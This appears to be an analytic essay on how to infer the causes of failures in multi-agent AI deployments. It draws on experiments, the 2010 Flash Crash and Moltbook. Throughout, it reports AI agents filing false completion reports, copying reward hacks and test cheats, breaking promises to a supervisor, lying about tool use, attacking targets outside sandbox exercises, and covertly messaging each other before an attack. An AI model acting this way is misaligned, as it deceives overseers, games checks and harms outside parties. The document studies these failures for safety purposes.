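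But the program had always generated the runs in the same order, and the classifier's task was in effect to say which run came first. Which secret went first was arbitrary, so a real effect of the secret should not have favoured one position, but several features did. One count of tool calls was higher in the first run in eight pairs and never higher in the second. Ogundoyin and Ikram therefore attributed the signal to how they had built the data, and added that a definitive test would need a random order or several runs for each secret. The research team could make the same mistake if it ran all its agents without the planted report on Monday and all those with it on Tuesday.

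### Motives that lead to the same behaviour

Even agents that act alone can do the same thing for different reasons, which makes their motives equifinal. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that tries to serve the user and one that tries to get a high score will behave identically as long as the grader gives high scores to what the user wants.

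Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these motives by changing what models believed. Convincing a model that the grader likes a certain coding style and seeing whether it adopts the style may not separate them, because the model may infer that users like the style too. In early tests, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. After learning from invented documents that EU law required a coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

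Højmark and colleagues therefore made the two parties disagree. They took two copies of a model and trained them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double).

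The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the users. If the model ignores both, the gap is about zero.

The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy. Højmark and colleagues also avoided putting the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognise them as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 interpreted a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code the way the user wanted.

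To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right one, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to the training, since the original model already favoured the grader and did not learn the new preference well. This is plausible, but it leaves some doubt about how well the method detects a preference for users.

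They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke its promise 9% of the time. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

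On coding style, the model's preference for the grader also grew during training, while its choices between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

Even this test cannot distinguish some motives from each other. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to prevent its developers from changing it. Either motive would lead it to follow the grader in these experiments.

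The research team could use the same method on the agent's false reports. The agent may describe unfinished work as finished to satisfy an automatic checker, or because it thinks the manager wants a clean log. The team could train one copy of the agent to believe that the checker rewards reports of success and the manager wants honest ones, and another copy to believe the reverse. If the first copy filed many more false reports, the agent would be following the checker, and if the second did, the manager.

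## Finding the cause of a failure that happened in deployment

Experiments on copies of an agent can show what it tends to do, but the company also wants to know why false reports appeared in its own log. The company could be right about its agents' tendencies and still be wrong about what caused those reports.

### What can cause a failure and what did

"Smoking causes cancer" is a general causal claim, and "smoking caused this patient's cancer" is a singular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) also uses the terms "type" and "token" causation. The general claim can be true even though many smokers never get cancer and some who do would have got it anyway. The research team uses its sandbox to test the general claim that reading a colleague's false report can lead an agent to write one. The claim that imitation caused the reports in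 the company's log is singular.

A general effect can be real but too weak to explain most individual cases. Suppose 20% of agents file a false report without having seen a colleague's, and 30% do after seeing one. If seeing a false report never stops an agent from filing its own, then 20 of every 30 agents that filed one after seeing a colleague's would have done so anyway. Imitation explains only a third of these cases. In Vaid's experiments, the corresponding rates of cheating were 4% and 94%, so by the same reasoning imitation explains about 96% of such cases. If the company's agents responded as strongly, and the records showed which of them had read a false report before filing their own, the team could be fairly confident that imitation caused those agents' false reports.

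The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. A later version requires only that the first would have been much less likely without the second, which suits agents that behave partly at random.

### When another cause gets there first

Lewis's test has trouble when a second cause would have produced the same effect. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had stood. Suzy's throw caused the break, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Mackie's account has trouble here too, because it requires that no other sufficient condition was present, and Billy's throw was one.

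Imitation could be in Billy's position. Suppose an agent drafts a false report because a sentence in its prompt encourages it to. It then opens the log, reads a colleague's false report and files its own draft unchanged. The sandbox shows that such agents copy false reports, and the company's records show that this agent read one before filing. Imitation would have been enough to produce a false report, but the prompt had already led the agent to write one.

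An intervention can also mislead the company. If the prompt and imitation can each sustain the false reports alone, hiding the log won't stop the reports, and a manager may conclude that imitation played no part. Correcting only the prompt won't stop them either. They will stop only when the company does both. Together, these results show that either cause is enough to sustain the reports, but not which one produced those already in the log.

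To find that out, the company has to trace the steps between cause and effect. It could check, for example, whether the draft existed before the agent opened the log. Lewis later suggested asking whether small changes to the cause would change the effect. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have broken differently, but a lighter rock from Billy would have made no difference. Copied reports should likewise vary with their source. If a colleague's false report named a file that doesn't exist and later reports named the same file, that would be good evidence of copying. Similar wording would be weaker evidence, because agents running on the same model tend to write alike.

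### Replaying a failure through a different cause

Software engineers have a similar problem with faults that appear only when several processes happen to run in a certain order. An engineer who restarts the program may never see the fault again. A replay debugger helps by producing an execution similar to the one that failed. Recording everything slows a program down, so some of these tools record little and infer the rest. One of them, ESD, records nothing and uses the bug report to work out an execution that ends in the same failure.

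Zamfir, Altekar and colleagues (2011) argue in *Debug Determinism* that such tools give up too much, because they may reproduce the same failure through a different root cause. The researchers studied a fault in Hypertable, a database spread over many machines. When several users loaded rows into the same table at once, several thousand rows went missing without any error message. Blocks of rows were moving to another machine while the old machine was still saving rows that belonged in those blocks. It kept those rows but left them out when someone requested the table.

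The same loss could have happened because a machine crashed after the upload, or because the program retrieving the table ran out of memory. A replay that showed a crash would match the bug report. But an engineer expects missing data after a crash, so they might conclude that the software was fine and leave the real fault in place.

Zamfir and colleagues use the term "debug determinism" for a tool's ability to reproduce consistently both the original failure and its original root cause. They also propose a score, called debugging fidelity:

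- 1 if the replay reproduces the failure and its original root cause
- 1/n if it reproduces the failure through a different root cause, where n is the number of possible root causes
- 0 if it does not reproduce the failure

ESD's approach scored 1/3 on the Hypertable fault, while an approach that recorded all the program's inputs and the order in which its parallel parts ran scored 1.

The 1/n is a rough convention. A replay that shows the wrong cause is wrong however many other causes there are, but it gets partial credit because an engineer may still learn something from it. Nobody can calculate n without a complete list of possible causes. Zamfir and colleagues say the Hypertable failure had at least three possible causes, so even 1/3 may be too high.

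The research team's sandbox works much like ESD, since it uses no records from the deployment and looks for some route to the same failure. To do better, the company would have to record each agent's prompts, the log entries it opened, the language model's replies and the order in which messages arrived. It would need the replies because the same prompt can produce a different one the next time. Recording all this for 10,000 agents might cost too much. Zamfir and colleagues suggest recording in detail only where the root cause is likely to be, or only after something unusual happens. The company could start detailed recording when a report contradicts the state of the system, but it might then miss the start of the trouble.

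What counts as the root cause also depends on what someone can fix. Zamfir and colleagues define it as the violation of a condition that the corrected program would have enforced. If the company can't retrain the language model, it may fix the failure by choosing another model, whereas the model's developer would look for the fault in the training.

### Weighing three suspects

The next example shows how much a successful sandbox run should change the team's mind, using invented numbers. The team considers three causes equally likely at first: imitation, a fault in the language model that all the agents share, and a faulty tool that tells agents a repair has succeeded when it hasn't. It estimates that imitation, if present, would produce this many false reports with a probability of 0.3. For the shared fault the figure is 0.8, and for the tool 0.6. Given that the failure happened, the probability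 of imitation is

0.3/(0.3 + 0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 18%.

The team then reproduces the failure in its sandbox and raises the value for imitation from 0.3 to 0.9. Imitation now ranks as the most likely cause, at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6), or 39%.

Next, the team reads the company's logs and finds no messages between agents before the first false reports. It would expect this with a probability of 0.05 under imitation, 0.6 under the shared fault and 0.5 under the faulty tool. (The first figure is above zero because the agents might have influenced one another in some way that the logs miss.) The probability of imitation falls to

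(0.9 × 0.05)/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.045/0.825 ≈ 5%.

| Cause | At the start | Given the failure | After the sandbox run | After the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 33% | 18% | 39% | 5% |
| Shared model fault | 33% | 47% | 35% | 58% |
| Faulty tool | 33% | 35% | 26% | 36% |

Without the sandbox run, the team's final probability that imitation caused the failure would have been about 2% instead of 5%. Even if the run had convinced the team that imitation always produces this failure, the probability would have been only 6%, so one look at the logs was more informative than any number of successful runs.

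The team also tested only one suspect. If it had built sandboxes for the shared fault and the faulty tool too, and the results had raised both of those figures to 0.9, the probability of each cause would have returned to a third before anyone read the logs. A team that first reproduces the failure using its favourite explanation will tend to overrate that explanation.

### A cause that is not on the list

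The calculation assumes that one of the three causes is responsible. Suppose the team now discovers that every false report came from agents in one department, although all departments use the same model, tool and log. This discovery has a probability of only 0.05 under each cause, so the percentages don't change, and the shared fault is still the most probable at 58%.

The team could have set aside 20% at the start for "something else", leaving about 27% for each named cause. It would then have to guess how likely the evidence would be under a cause that nobody has described. If it guesses 0.5 each for the failure, the logs and the single department, the probability of "something else" is 19% after the logs and 69% after the last discovery, while that of the shared fault drops to 18%. These guesses are rough, but they allow the evidence to lower the combined probability of the named causes.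 Someone might then remember that the department's manager had edited its agents' prompt.

### The Flash Crash of May 2010

The US stock market's "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 left far better records than most failures, but investigators were still arguing about its cause years later. Share prices fell by 5–6% in about four and a half minutes, with no news to explain it, and recovered most of the loss within the next 15 minutes.

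*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account, in which staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced the crash to a mutual fund company that started selling at 2:32 p.m. in an already unsettled market. It sold E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs can trade many times a second, bought some of these contracts at first and then traded them back and forth with each other. By 2:45:28 the offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

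The official account named several causes. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit". Others doubted that the fund was a cause at all. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, pointed out that the fund made less than 5% of the sales during the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but the official figures support the second point, since the fund had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. The fund could still be a cause, because its earlier sales may have used up the willing buyers.

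Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports a rival theory from Eric Hunsader, head of the market data firm Nanex. Hunsader blamed a single trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds.

In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had not been among the original suspects, had contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price without intending them to go through. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this allegation with order records from 34 days. An extra 2,400 sell orders of the kind Sarao typically placed lowered prices over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In the crash, the price of the contracts fell by about 500 basis points.

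This is strong evidence against the claim that such orders generally move prices much. It is weaker evidence about what they did on 6 May, because some trading programs may have reacted to them in that unusual market. Aldrich and colleagues think Sarao's orders probably didn't cause the crash, but accept that nobody can rule that out afterwards.

Aldrich and colleagues also found a possible cause that nobody had considered. Reports of trades in a large index fund began to arrive late almost exactly when the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. They could not yet tell whether traders had withdrawn because they were getting stale prices or the rush of trading had caused the delays.

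### Simulated crashes with and without a seller

Several agent-based models reproduce a flash crash. In *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500*, Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012) simulated the market with several classes of trader that differ in how fast they place orders and where. They write that their experiments "confirm the leading hypothesis" about the cause of the crash, but "confirm" is too strong because other models produce a crash without the fund.

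*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) simulates a market with no large seller. Slow traders trade at fixed intervals, and high-frequency traders join in only when the last price change was big enough. The high-frequency traders match their orders to the volume on offer and cancel them quickly. Sometimes their orders happen to be concentrated on the selling side, and the price collapses. Runs of 1,200 simulated minutes averaged 8.8 crashes with the high-frequency traders and none without them.

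Twenty hours is about three days of US trading, so the simulated market crashes nearly three times a day. Real crashes of this size are rare, which is evidence against at least the model's settings. In the trading records, Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders were building up holdings as prices fell, which is hard to reconcile with their selling having caused the crash. This isn't decisive, because the model's result concerns orders and the records show completed trades. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change during the crash, but this doesn't help decide between the explanations, since the simulated traders keep to the same rules throughout.

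Aldrich and colleagues built their own simulation, in which either an ordinary trader or one of two high-frequency traders acts at each step. If the price has just fallen twice in a row, the high-frequency traders sell and push it down further. Aldrich and colleagues ran the simulation with and without this extra selling. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 that crashed.

| Share of turns taken by ordinary traders | Without the large seller | With the large seller |
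|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 60% | 45 | 54 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |

Aldrich and colleagues present the simulation as support for the official account. But under Lewis's test for chancy causes, whether the seller causes the simulated crash depends on the share of turns ordinary traders take. When they take 70%, the seller doubles the chance of a crash. When they take 60%, a crash is nearly as likely without the seller, and the difference of nine crashes between 100 runs with the seller and 100 without could easily be luck. Whether the fund caused the real crash would then depend on how many ordinary traders were still in the market that afternoon, which only the market's records could show. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that other models could produce similar crashes.

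A simulation can be more informative where it fails to match the real event. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) gives its simulated fund the same selling pattern as the real one. The simulated prices crash and recover, but they don't show the long period of volatility that followed the real crash, because the simulated traders have no lasting response to volatility. A sell order and some simple traders therefore don't fully explain the real event.

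The records were more useful than the simulations for testing the rival accounts, but investigators relied on many of the same records. The official report also drew partly on an early version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

### Which agent and which step

When language-model agents fail, investigators can often read the messages and reasoning that led to the failure, whereas investigators of a market can see who traded with whom but rarely know why. The agents' logs are long, so researchers have begun to automate the work of finding which agent caused a task to fail and at which step, which they call failure attribution.

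*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tests three ways of having a language model find the mistake that caused a failure from the log. The model can read the whole log at once. It can read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake it finds. Or it can decide which half of the log contains the mistake and repeat this on that half until one step remains.

Small errors compound quickly in the last two methods. A log of 64 steps takes six halvings, so a model that picks the right half 90% of the time finds the right step 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A model that reads step by step and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound steps has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of reaching a mistake at step 20. Reading the whole log at once avoids both problems, but the model has to pick one step out of 64 in a single judgement.

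Even a perfect reader would need a definition of the cause. Suppose one agent misreads a test result at step 3, a second agent approves the repair at step 5 without checking it, and a third reports it as finished at step 8. Correcting any one of these steps would have prevented the false report. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several combinations of agent and step can meet such a counterfactual test. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead places the cause at the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. Here that is step 8, because the third agent could still have checked the repair before reporting it. Someone who preferred the earliest mistake would blame the first agent. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents, each with its own steps and types of error, which seems to fit this case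 better.

With language models, it is also hard to establish that failure had become inevitable. An investigator can restart the agents from the state recorded after a given step and let them continue, say, 30 times. Even if every attempt fails, success may still be possible, because a group that succeeds one time in ten would fail all 30 attempts about 4% of the time.

The company could use the same kind of restart to test its singular claim. It would take one agent that filed a false report, restore everything the agent had seen before writing it, and let the agent write the report again 50 times. It would then repeat this with the colleague's false report removed from the log. If the agent wrote a false report in 45 of the first 50 attempts and 5 of the second 50, imitation very probably caused the original false report. This test is still a simulation, but it starts from the deployment's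 records instead of a researcher's idea of the deployment. It requires the same version of the language model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

Searching a log for the decisive step will not find causes outside the log. If a manager's edit to the prompt led an agent to overstate its work, the search will find the step where the agent did so and attribute the failure to the agent. *ASCon* aims to identify why a failure occurred as well as who was responsible and when, but it answers "why" by choosing from a set of failure modes. If the company knows only that an agent misreported a result, it still does not know whether the agent learned to do this from its training, its prompt or a colleague.

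### Human steering on Moltbook

Sometimes a person causes the failure. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents had claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and posted manifestos against humanity. Owners could tell their agents what to post, and a security hole let outsiders post as any agent, but many people took the posts as behaviour that had emerged among the agents.

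Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to separate human prompting from the agents' own activity. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours give well over 1. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

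Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had gone viral. None came from a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concluded that the viral stories were overwhelmingly the work of humans. This may be right, but the timing evidence is weak. Li could classify only four of the six originators by timing, and four agents picked at random from the 9,838 would have a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including no autonomous ones.

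Li also compared how common the themes were before and after a security breach that took Moltbook offline and forced owners to reconnect their agents. Posts against humanity fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%, which Li interprets as a sign that these posts had depended on human effort. But all six themes declined, including the phrase "my human", which Li traces to Moltbook's own instructions to agents. The themes may have gone out of fashion, or the owners who liked them may not have come back.

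The breach was also Li's main check on the timing method, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of which agents returned first. According to one passage, it was the human-influenced agents, because their owners were paying attention, but according to another, it was the autonomous agents, because they needed no reconfiguration. Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin, which would have been the best check.

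Timing is much better evidence about four accounts that wrote about 32% of the comments Li analysed. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Independent agents that wake every few hours would rarely comment so close together, so the accounts almost certainly shared a controller or script.

For most agents, irregular posting has innocent explanations, such as an unreliable computer or an agent that posts more when it finds something interesting. Regular posting doesn't show independence either. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If a file told an agent to despise humanity and the agent published a manifesto every four hours, Li's method would count it as autonomous. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird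 to Happen* (2026), owners described influencing the material and direction of their agents' posts more than individual posts, and one owner's agent said that its strategy was fixed but the execution was its own.

To find out why an agent posted a manifesto, an investigator would need its files and its owner's prompts as well as the times of its posts. The investigator could then restart the agent as it was just before the post, remove the owner's instructions one at a time, and see whether it still wrote a manifesto.

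## Which safety claims a multi-agent sandbox can support

An investigator can restart an agent from its records only after it has failed, but companies also have to make decisions before anything goes wrong, and sandbox experiments are often the best evidence they have. They may use the results to claim that a failure is possible, that it will occur at a certain rate, that it has a certain cause, that a certain remedy will work, or that the system is safe because no failure appeared. The same experiment can strongly support one of these claims and provide almost no support for another.

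| Claim about the deployed system | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The failure is possible | One clear case, under conditions the system could meet |
| It will occur at a certain rate | A representative sample of real tasks, and a record of how earlier forecasts turned out |
| It has a certain cause | An experiment that varies the suspected cause, and data on how often that cause is present in deployment |
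| A certain remedy will work | A trial of the remedy where the company will use it |
| The system is safe | Enough varied trials, agents that behave as they would outside a test, and a check that can detect the failure |

### The failure is possible

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task, can spread from one coding agent to others. It spread even from agents running on small models to agents running on stronger ones, so a company can't assume that its best agents won't pick it up from the rest. But Hu and colleagues induced the first case deliberately, in some experiments by describing the exploit in the agent's instructions, so their result doesn't show how often reward hacking would start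 without such help.

A single case can also show that something is possible without making clear what. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the Astra model difficult cybersecurity exercises where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by contributing malicious code to an open-source project. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Other language models simulated the internet, so no real project was at risk.

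Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the two cases show much less about what it would do to real ones. The institute was still studying this, and noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond the limits set for them. So an agent that attacks only what it believes to be fake could still do real damage.

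### The failure will occur at a certain rate

The 2 cases in 500 do not mean that 0.4% of deployed agents will attack outsiders, because the institute chose an exercise that would tempt agents to do so. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) report a much higher rate, with 47.1% of test episodes across 12 agents ending in unsafe behaviour. They generated 1,072 scenarios, 67 for each of sixteen kinds of risk, and had a language model play an outsider who put pressure on the agent at every turn. The 47.1% is an average over those scenarios, so it would fall if they added easier ones, and it isn't an estimate of how often agents behave unsafely in deployment.

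To forecast how often agents will misbehave, researchers need tasks that resemble the ones agents will receive. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled users' conversations with one of OpenAI's deployed models, removed the model's last reply from each, and had a new model write a replacement. An automatic grader measured how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and those rates were the forecast. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on its real conversations.

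The researchers tested the method on several releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They mainly compared the method with OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

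The forecasts of the rates were fairly good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor worked about as well on average, because many of the rates hardly changed. For false claims to have completed a task, the forecast was 281 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 259, while the previous model's rate was 256. The simulation was more useful where a rate changed. It forecast that the model would lie about its tools in 198 cases per 100,000, up from 65 for the previous model, and the actual rate was 207.

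The models also had little reason to suspect that the simulated conversations were tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material in traditional evaluations.

Williams and colleagues could predict that lying about tools would triple without knowing why. The new model wrote the replies itself, so whatever made it lie in real use probably made it lie in the simulation too. A company that only wants to know how many staff it needs for complaints may not care about the reason. But someone who doesn't know why a forecast works can't easily tell when it will stop working.

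In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. This began with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automatic search of the simulated replies would have revealed it before release. But for GPT-5.4 they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a better forecast. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and the real software, and say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

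Williams and colleagues simulate only one reply at a time. In early experiments with chats, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but in a group of agents it could matter a great deal. Suppose four of a company's agents file a false report each day unprompted, and each false report leads to 0.5 more through imitation, for a total of 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8. The company is considering a new model that would start just as often but copy more, so that each false report would lead to 0.9 more. If it replays the existing log with the new model, the agents see the old model's eight false reports, and the forecast is

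4 + 8 × 0.9 = 11.2.

After the switch, the new agents would read one another's reports, and the total would rise to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. The company could forecast this only by letting the new agents interact or by knowing that its agents imitate one another.

Simulated users can also distort a rate. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues, who compared customers played by language models with real people in four countries. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so adding the same amount to every score would not correct the results.

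### The failure has a certain cause

To identify a cause, researchers have to vary it themselves. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. Vaid preregistered the design, sample size and predictions. Most experiments had 84 agents per condition, making six attempts at each of 14 programming problems. The agents in a condition were separate sessions of one model, and Vaid decided what each saw in the record of its teammates' work. So if more agents cheated in one condition than in another, differences in the problems or the agents were unlikely to explain it.

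The cheating rate was 94% after an accepted cheat and 4% after honest work, but seeing the cheat may not explain the whole gap. Live teammates wrote that record, so Vaid did not choose which agents saw a cheat, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat may also lead its teammates to cheat. In a later experiment, Vaid avoided this difficulty by setting the number of accepted cheats in the record.

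| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Other experiments tested which features of the cheat led agents to cheat. Vaid suggests that the label "accepted" may act as permission, and that agents may also learn a working method from the cheat. The evidence supports both. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record labelled it accepted than when it was labelled rejected or had no label. But when a reviewing agent rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Lone agents also cheated more after seeing the cheat's code as an anonymous snippet (12 of 60, versus 4 of 60 without it), and telling them that it came from an accepted teammate made no further difference.

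Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Imitation probably explains most, but not necessarily all, of this difference. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with only 2 of 314 agents with an empty record. Some agents in the networks may therefore have cheated because honest work kept failing.

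These experiments establish what seeing a cheat does to an agent in this sandbox. They can't establish how much cheating in a company comes from imitation, because that also depends on how often the company's agents see an accepted cheat. Let e be the share of agents that see one, p₁ the rate of cheating among them, and p₀ the rate among the rest. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the share of all cheating that results from seeing a cheat is

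e(p₁ − p₀) / [p₀ + e(p₁ − p₀)].

For gpt-4.1, p₀ is 0.09 and p₁ is 0.86. If half of the agents see an accepted cheat, imitation accounts for 81% of the cheating, but if only one in a hundred does, it accounts for 8%. The effect on an agent that sees a cheat is the same in both companies, so to find imitation's share, a manager would have to count how many agents had opened a log that contained an accepted cheat.

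The effect may not carry over to other models or tasks either. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, but Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Which model copies more often may depend on the task, so a company would need to measure p₀ and p₁ with its own model and its own kind of work.

### A certain remedy will work

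A remedy is an intervention, so researchers can test it in a sandbox. In Vaid's networks, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the first measurements when the honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% were when the honest agents posted warnings. In a team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already labelled it accepted. A company that copied this remedy but issued its warnings late might therefore find it less effective. Vaid also makes the sensible recommendation that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, but none of the 17 experiments tried this.

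Developers can also train a model not to repeat a failure, but then it is hard to know how far the improvement extends. After the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a shared cache and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI tested Astra under similar conditions. The news site Transformer reports that Astra's rate of misbehaviour on this test was 0.0%. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, thought that several specific misbehaviours falling from a high rate to almost zero looked like "whack-a-mole", in which developers suppress each problem without removing the drive behind it.

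One way to examine this objection is to test the model on failures that the remedy did not target, and the results are mixed. The UK AI Security Institute's exercises were also based on recent incidents, and Astra still attacked outsiders in some of them. But in OpenAI's simulated offices, which had email, web browsing and sales software, Astra caused unwanted outcomes in 3.4% of tests, compared with 18.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That looks like a broader improvement, although OpenAI had also trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so its training had partly targeted these failures.

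The best evidence for a remedy is a trial in the system where people will use it. *MAS4BE* (Wang, Zhao and Ma, 2026) describes such a trial for a sandbox that helps an online marketplace sell paid services to merchants. Language models simulate about 20,000 merchants and the 30 sales staff who contact them, while written rules limit how much each conversation can change a merchant's state. The sandbox then helps decide which merchants the real staff should contact.

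Wang and colleagues randomly divided 29,526 merchants into three equal groups. Staff used the company's existing ranking for one group, a new ranking that included the sandbox's results for another, and the same new ranking without those results for the third. Within 28 days, 1.85% of merchants made a first purchase with the existing ranking, compared with 2.43% with the new ranking and 1.89% with the new ranking minus the sandbox's results. The sandbox therefore seems to have helped, though Wang and colleagues call the result borderline. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement from including its results runs from 0.07 to 1.01 percentage points.

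The same sandbox also makes what-if projections, which are much less certain. It predicts that raising each salesperson's limit from 3 contacts a day to 10 would increase sales by 14.7%, and that raising it to 20 would add nothing more. Without calibration, it simulated about 40 sales a day for a product that actually had about 24. Nobody has tried the other limits, and Wang and colleagues say that the projections lack an external causal criterion. The field trial does not supply one, because it tested whom to contact without changing the number of contacts. The company could test these projections by randomly giving some staff a higher limit.

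The field trial doesn't show that the simulated merchants influence one another as real ones do, either. The simulated daily averages followed the real ones closely over 28 days, with an average correlation of 0.84 across four products. But in a test on one product with a smaller language model, removing all the mechanisms by which the wider population affected a merchant lowered the correlation only from 0.643 to 0.625, a drop not much larger than the variation between runs. As with Artificial Anasazi, most of the fit seems to come from something other than the interactions. A safety team could likewise use its sandbox to choose the right agents to audit and still be wrong about what would happen if it blocked their messages.

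### Acting before the cause is known

A company that waits for proof of what causes a failure may let a serious one happen in the meantime. OpenAI acted without waiting for such proof when it determined that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. It tightened security, monitored all the model's tool use, and paused any work that didn't comply. Showing that a failure is possible can justify this kind of precaution, and the decision often doesn't require knowing the cause.

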